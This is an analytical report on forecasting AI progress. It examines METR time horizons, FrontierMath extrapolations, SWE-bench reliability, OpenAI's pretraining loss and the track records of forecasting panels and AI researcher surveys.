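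Hinton now tries to predict job losses by asking whether demand for a service will grow when it gets cheaper. He thinks it will for scans but not much for call centres, where he expects AI to replace all the workers. His interviewer replied that people who build AI for customer service say software now handles the simple requests and human agents spend longer on each remaining call. Hinton may be right about call centres, but he gave no date in that exchange, and he described the work as looking up correct answers, much as he had once described radiology as looking at scans.

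## What measured trends showed, and where they misled

Trend data are less open to the kind of arguments that followed Hinton's and Amodei's forecasts, because researchers define a quantity before they measure it. Since March 2025, METR has published one such quantity, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

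### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It runs each model six times on every task and records the successes.

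Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR describes this decline with log-odds. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 and a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of that number, which is 0 at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*),

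where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is 0 and *p* is 50 percent, so *h* is the time horizon.

Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 67 percent of two-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 33 percent of eight-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to work four times out of five could therefore rely on it only for tasks of up to an hour.

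METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

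The people METR times are also new to the task, so they usually take longer than someone who already knows the project. This helps explain why using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, could still slow down the developers in METR's first experiment, who had spent an average of five years on their projects.

### From one hour to 27

The table gives horizons for some of the strongest models, by the date METR first reported a figure. The estimates for 2025 come from a revised set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced the following January.

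| Model | First reported | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent confidence interval (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This rate is rough because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

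METR's first published doubling time, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. Its November 2026 estimate was about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 10-fold in a year at the newer rate, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original one. At the original rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

Some of the apparent speed-up came from a change of tasks, not from new models. In its January revision, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested many of the same models. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. This steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR considered the new set an improvement but acknowledged that it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

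Measuring tasks by human time may also distort the trend. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

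The early GPT-4 versions had horizons of about three and a half minutes on the revised tasks, so models crossed that easy range on the way to an hour. The growth up to early 2025 may therefore look faster than the underlying progress was. But Fithian found the usual assumption close to correct for longer tasks, so this doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 12.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

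The confidence intervals in the table get wider as the models improve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top of the interval is about three times the bottom, while for Opus 4.6 it is more than 12 times. To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and few such tasks remained. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on the January set unreliable.

Adding a long task takes somebody days of work. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the others. With so little data on long tasks, the choice of statistical method matters more. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less.

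The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which could make Opus 4.6's 12 hours anything from five to 28. If the same error multiplies every horizon, the growth rate stays the same. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

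By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The time people take to do a task is a less useful yardstick once they no longer do it better than models. METR also wants to measure work that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these are closer to research, but they depend on human graders, so they take longer and are harder to repeat exactly.

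### FrontierMath on two scales

A time horizon has no upper limit, but most benchmark scores stop at 100 percent, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, shows how much the choice of extrapolation method can matter. The best score rose from about 2 percent at its launch in late 2024 to 40 percent by the end of 2025.

If we treat that interval as one year, a straight line adds another 38 points, reaching 78 percent at the end of 2026, and would pass 100 percent in 2027. A straight line in log-odds stays below 100 percent because it multiplies the odds by the same factor each year. The odds rose from 2/98, or 0.020, at launch to 40/60, or 0.667, at the end of 2025, a factor of about 33. Multiplying by that factor again gives odds of almost 22, or a score of about 96 percent, at the end of 2026.

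On the log-odds scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 50 to 67 percent or from 96 to 98. This scale is often realistic for a benchmark with a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. As a model improves, its score on such a benchmark rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. However, progress may not be steady on this scale, and errors in the problems can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

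The starting point matters even more. In December 2024, weeks after the launch, OpenAI reported that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 24 percent. Measured from that score, the odds only doubled in 2025, and another doubling would give 58 percent.

| Score in late 2024 | Scale | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | Percentage points | 69 percent | 78 percent |
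| 2 percent | Log-odds | 90 percent | 96 percent |
| 24 percent | Percentage points | 52 percent | 56 percent |
| 24 percent | Log-odds | 54 percent | 58 percent |

According to Todd, models had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The log-odds line from 2 percent came closest but was still slightly too low. The choice of scale makes little difference to the forecasts that start at 24 percent, because a log-odds line is almost straight in the middle of the range.

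In December 2025, a forecaster had good reasons for either starting point. Models that outsiders could test had scored two percent, but leaving out o3 meant ignoring the strongest result of 2024. An honest forecaster would have given a range from the high fifties to the high nineties and stated the assumption behind each end. This case does not show that forecasters should always use log-odds and the earliest score.

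Whether progress on FrontierMath sped up in 2026 also depends on this choice. The score rose from 40 to 94 percent in nine months, a gain of 3.2 in log-odds (using natural logarithms), or 4.2 a year. That is slightly faster than the previous year's rate of 3.5 if that year's starting score is taken as 2 percent, but more than five times the rate of 0.75 if it is taken as 24 percent.

The benchmark has little left to measure. When its hardest section, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

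### Passing the tests and doing the job

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming benchmark built from problems in real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

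Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the errors don't reliably cancel. If a test accepts only one particular solution, a model that has memorised it passes, while a model that works out a different but equally good solution fails. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation rather than better programming.

METR asked the software projects' maintainers to review changes by recent AI agents that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these changes, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. At that rate, a model that passed the tests on 80 percent of the problems would have produced acceptable changes for only about 40 percent.

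This is a good example of practitioners correcting a benchmark, because the maintainers saw faults that the automatic tests missed. Their reviews are also much better evidence than a programmer's post about one bad experience, since METR chose which changes they reviewed. But the reviews mainly correct the level of the scores. If the maintainers had rejected half of the passing changes every year, a doubled score would still mean twice as many acceptable changes. METR also noted that agents might do better with human feedback, which a programmer at work would normally give.

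Benchmark designers can build this kind of judgement into the score. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1 percent, which left plenty of room to measure further progress.

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores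 on its index of AI capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios are a strong reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means a model can do more than three days of an employee's work. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly. Naam's comparison used horizons estimated from other benchmark scores, which may account for some of the gap. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work.

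Naam's finding about growth is more of a problem for forecasters. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work will keep widening.

### High scores and consistent answers

A single score can also hide how often a model gets easy questions wrong. Google researchers tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly.

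The five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

The drop is about what independent errors would produce. A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each try would get five in a row right only 86 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, as GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks illustrate, but a small error rate can still add up over a day of use.

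Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and miss its worst. Their own exam draws its questions from known failures, so it somewhat exaggerates the weaknesses. It is more useful for finding what still goes wrong than for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use.

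### When the slope changes

The growth rate a trend line shows also depends on how far back the line goes. In early 2025, METR's time horizons seemed to have grown faster since 2024, but it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. The evidence for that rate was at first only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a later post on LessWrong. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) still thought progress was only somewhat faster than before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

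METR's January 2026 revision gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Extended for a year from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, these trends give horizons of 19, 37 and 92 hours. All three forecasts use METR's own data, but the highest is almost five times the lowest.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same dilemma. In January, Cotra had leaned towards the slower trend line, but within weeks Opus 4.6 had made so much of the progress she predicted that her forecast felt "much too conservative". She also warned against taking the model's 12-hour figure literally.

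The LessWrong post argued that the fast growth would probably end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. When this used 1 percent of a company's computing power, the company could increase it tenfold by shifting another 9 percent from other uses. Once it uses half, the company can at most double it without buying more computers. This is a sound reason to expect an eventual slowdown, but METR's 3.6-month estimate in November 2026 shows no sign of one.

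Epoch AI found evidence that the new training methods had caused the earlier acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, which is based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in their recent training. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of work that companies were training for.

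An industry-wide trend can also combine changes that happened at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist broke down Epoch AI's capability index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's changed little then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company set the industry's pace after its single speedup.

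This suggests another explanation for METR's finding, published in November 2026, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Many people credited coding agents, but Anthropic may have been late to get the full benefit of reinforcement learning. If so, the doubling is weak evidence that AI now speeds up its own development. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because programmers such as Karpathy also noticed a large improvement in coding agents in late 2025.

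### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest change of slope in 2026 appeared in pretraining loss, a measure that outsiders seldom see. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity expresses the same measure on a different scale. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

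*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models for METR. All were tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it. METR noted that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

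The ratio depends on how one fits the line, and METR gives a range of four to ten times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape was a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was small. It had also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the numbers. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the drop, but thought it possible.

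gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a less dramatic explanation for the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then solved its problems and released the accumulated improvements together in early 2026. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the last few months. Combining METR's two slopes gives a fall of about 0.05 a year since late 2022, which is twice the early rate but less than a third of the recent one. The recent rate would then be a burst of catching up, and extending it through 2027 would be a mistake.

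Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss curve. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report from Techkoll, reports that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account of a stall at OpenAI, though there may also have been a real acceleration at both companies.

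Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, so the trends in loss and benchmark scores need not shift at the same time.

OpenAI's older models show how far loss and capability can diverge. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that period, time horizons on METR's tasks rose from minutes to hours, and a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed nearly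 all of that progress.

Loss has the advantage that models cannot saturate it as they did FrontierMath, but a loss value has no obvious practical meaning. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

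## Forecasting panels scored against results and simple trend lines

Extending a trend line takes judgement about how far it will continue and whether it will bend. Several organisations now put such questions to large groups of people, ask for numbers or probabilities with deadlines, and publish the answers so that others can check them. These panels also record the opinions of people who would never have made a public bet.

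### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about world events. The others were experts in relevant fields, such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could convince each other, so it rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

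By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI test results. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these 38 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
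| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, so they did not know about ChatGPT, which came out a month later. But Google's Minerva had scored 50 percent on MATH in the month the tournament began, and that result had already made Matthew Barnett doubt his bets.

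A separate series of contests produced the same ranking. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

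The experts' advantage on AI does not mean experts are better forecasters in general. In the 2022 tournament, they expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about clean energy.

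### Why simple rules did as well as people

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

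*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

The tournament favoured the simple rules because many of its questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In an invented example, 20 questions are each about a different unusual event, and only one of the events happens. Forecasting 0 percent every time gives a Brier score of 1/20, or 0.05. A forecaster who gives 50 percent to the event that happens and 25 percent to each of the other 19 gets (0.25 + 19 × 0.0625)/20, or about 0.072, which is a worse score even though only the forecaster gave any warning of the event.

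The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions, because it would have kept the MATH score at its 2022 level and ruled out an olympiad gold. The published comparison pools all 38 questions, so it does not show how trend extrapolation did on the AI questions alone. Extrapolation could have done well on them, as it would have on Barnett's MMLU milestone.

The institute had also hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views about long-range risks deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. That is not very surprising, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and few of them concern what people dispute about human extinction. Two people can agree about next year's MATH score and still disagree about whether anyone could control an AI much smarter than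 humans. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence for either side.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The participants were not a representative sample, but they forecast benchmark scores well.

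| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast (after OpenAI's o3) | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
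| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the model's starting code, and 1 matches that of a human expert's solution. The result in the table is Gemini 3 Pro's on five of the seven problems, and another model might have scored higher.

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. The margin was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasters were off by 7.1 points and the rule would have been off by 9.2 if it had started from o3's score. Assuming no change works badly for new benchmarks on which models are improving quickly.

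The FrontierMath forecast depended partly on when people answered the survey. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24 percent already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, its results would have looked like another case of forecasters underestimating AI.

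The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some had not extrapolated earlier scores, and others thought companies would withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny.

The forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

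But the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster thought 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4 percent, but only around 0.6 percent did. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much other people think about it.

This survey also found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

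### The monthly expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members for new forecasts every month for three years. At its launch the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct one of its first findings, about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Comments under its *Introducing LEAP* explain that it had misread a question that asked members to predict how the panel itself would later judge progress. A member could be certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid and still be sure that the rapid scenario won't happen, so an answer of 25 percent doesn't mean that the member gives the scenario a 25 percent chance.

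Median forecasts also leave out a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

Several of LEAP's early forecasts were soon out of date. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it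 looked. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

The FrontierMath forecasts reached policymakers through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, which used them as evidence of what experts expected. The experts' median forecast was 55 percent accuracy by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. Models had already reached 40 percent when the report came out, and they were at 94 percent seven months later.

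AI had almost reached LEAP's year-end forecast for METR's time horizons before the survey closed. In the survey, which opened on April 20, 2026, members predicted the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours at the start. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

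A simple trend line would have given a higher number than the panel's median. METR's doubling times from January were 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on the starting year. They were for 50 percent reliability, but if they also apply at 80 percent, 1.5 hours on April 20 would grow to 3.7, 5.8 or 10.9 hours by the end of the year, 255 days later. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

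The members have also raised their expectations about AI's impact by 2040. LEAP uses a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half. The public's average hardly changed.

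On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Someone who gives exactly those two answers thinks there is only a 40 percent chance of such agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though news stories could easily shorten the forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050".

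### What AI researchers expected

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask people who have published at the field's leading conferences. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the latest round, in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

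This was a very large miss. Other forecasts suggest that the researchers gave 2026 a small chance, though a median date does not show how small. LEAP's median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2027. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, put his estimate at 7 percent by December 2027.

The first round of the survey had looked much better. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts with events up to about the end of 2022. Of the forecasts he could score as too early or too late, six were too early and six were too late. The researchers had also predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

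Researchers answered the same questions in the 2022 round and predicted badly. Nine milestones came earlier than they had predicted and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine within three months of the survey, though the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would be able to win at top-level poker in 2027, although it had beaten leading players in 2019.

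Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date is. The typical date predicted in 2022 was three years later than the one predicted in 2016. It would have stayed the same if respondents had believed in fixed dates and learned nothing new, and it would have moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. Choosing a number that sounds reasonable could therefore produce good forecasts in one period and bad ones in the next.

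The wording of a question matters at least as much. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the surveyed researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. People with a worked-out view would not give answers 69 years apart to two such similar questions.

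In 2016, researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037, which was still about a decade too late.

### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

Todd's October 2026 review found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

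Todd also considered *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research, and its abilities then grow explosively. Todd cites the project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. That makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. If that pace continued, an event set in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

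That estimate deserves some caution because the people who wrote the scenario also graded it. *AI 2027* described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, whereas the panels gave medians. A forecaster who thinks long delays are possible can have a median date well after the most likely one, so comparing the scenario with the panels' medians makes its writers' overall expectations look more aggressive than they were.

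Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the groups had not answered the same questions. Panel members gave numbers with dates, while most of the company leaders' forecasts were remarks in interviews and posts. Whoever scores those remarks has to decide which ones count and what they meant, and Amodei's prediction about code shows how much the score can depend on those decisions. Todd also had a reason to like the conclusion, since critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating company hype. But he also scored his own forecasts and admitted that several had been much too slow.

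If company leaders count as only a little too optimistic when events take three times as long as they predicted, then a panel counts as only a little too pessimistic when events take a third as long, such as six months instead of 18. Even by this lenient standard, LEAP's experts were more than a little too pessimistic about FrontierMath. They expected a score of 75 percent to take four or five years, and it took little more than one. The ranking of company leaders above the panels therefore seems right for benchmarks, although averaging over the leaders hides how far off Elon Musk was.

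The groups did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. Most had also expected 4 percent of work tasks to be done with AI by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7 percent, a much smaller miss than the ones in mathematics.

### Many questions, few tests

The questions were closely related, so the cautious forecasters' misses are not dozens of independent failures. A model that reasons better scores higher in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity at once, and also brings in more revenue. Epoch AI notes that the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they measure the same general ability.

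A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If every pair of questions has correlation *r*, then *n* questions give about as much information about a forecaster's average error as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Even 1,000 such questions would be worth less than two independent tests.

For the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four results had a single cause, such as companies spending far more on training than people expected, they should count as roughly one test with a ratio between 2 and 4.

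Most of the forecasts in this section also cover the same few years, when progress was unusually fast, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid change would have looked good even without insight. The researchers of 2016 looked well calibrated until progress sped up. The current ranking of forecasters could reverse just as quickly if progress slows in 2027.

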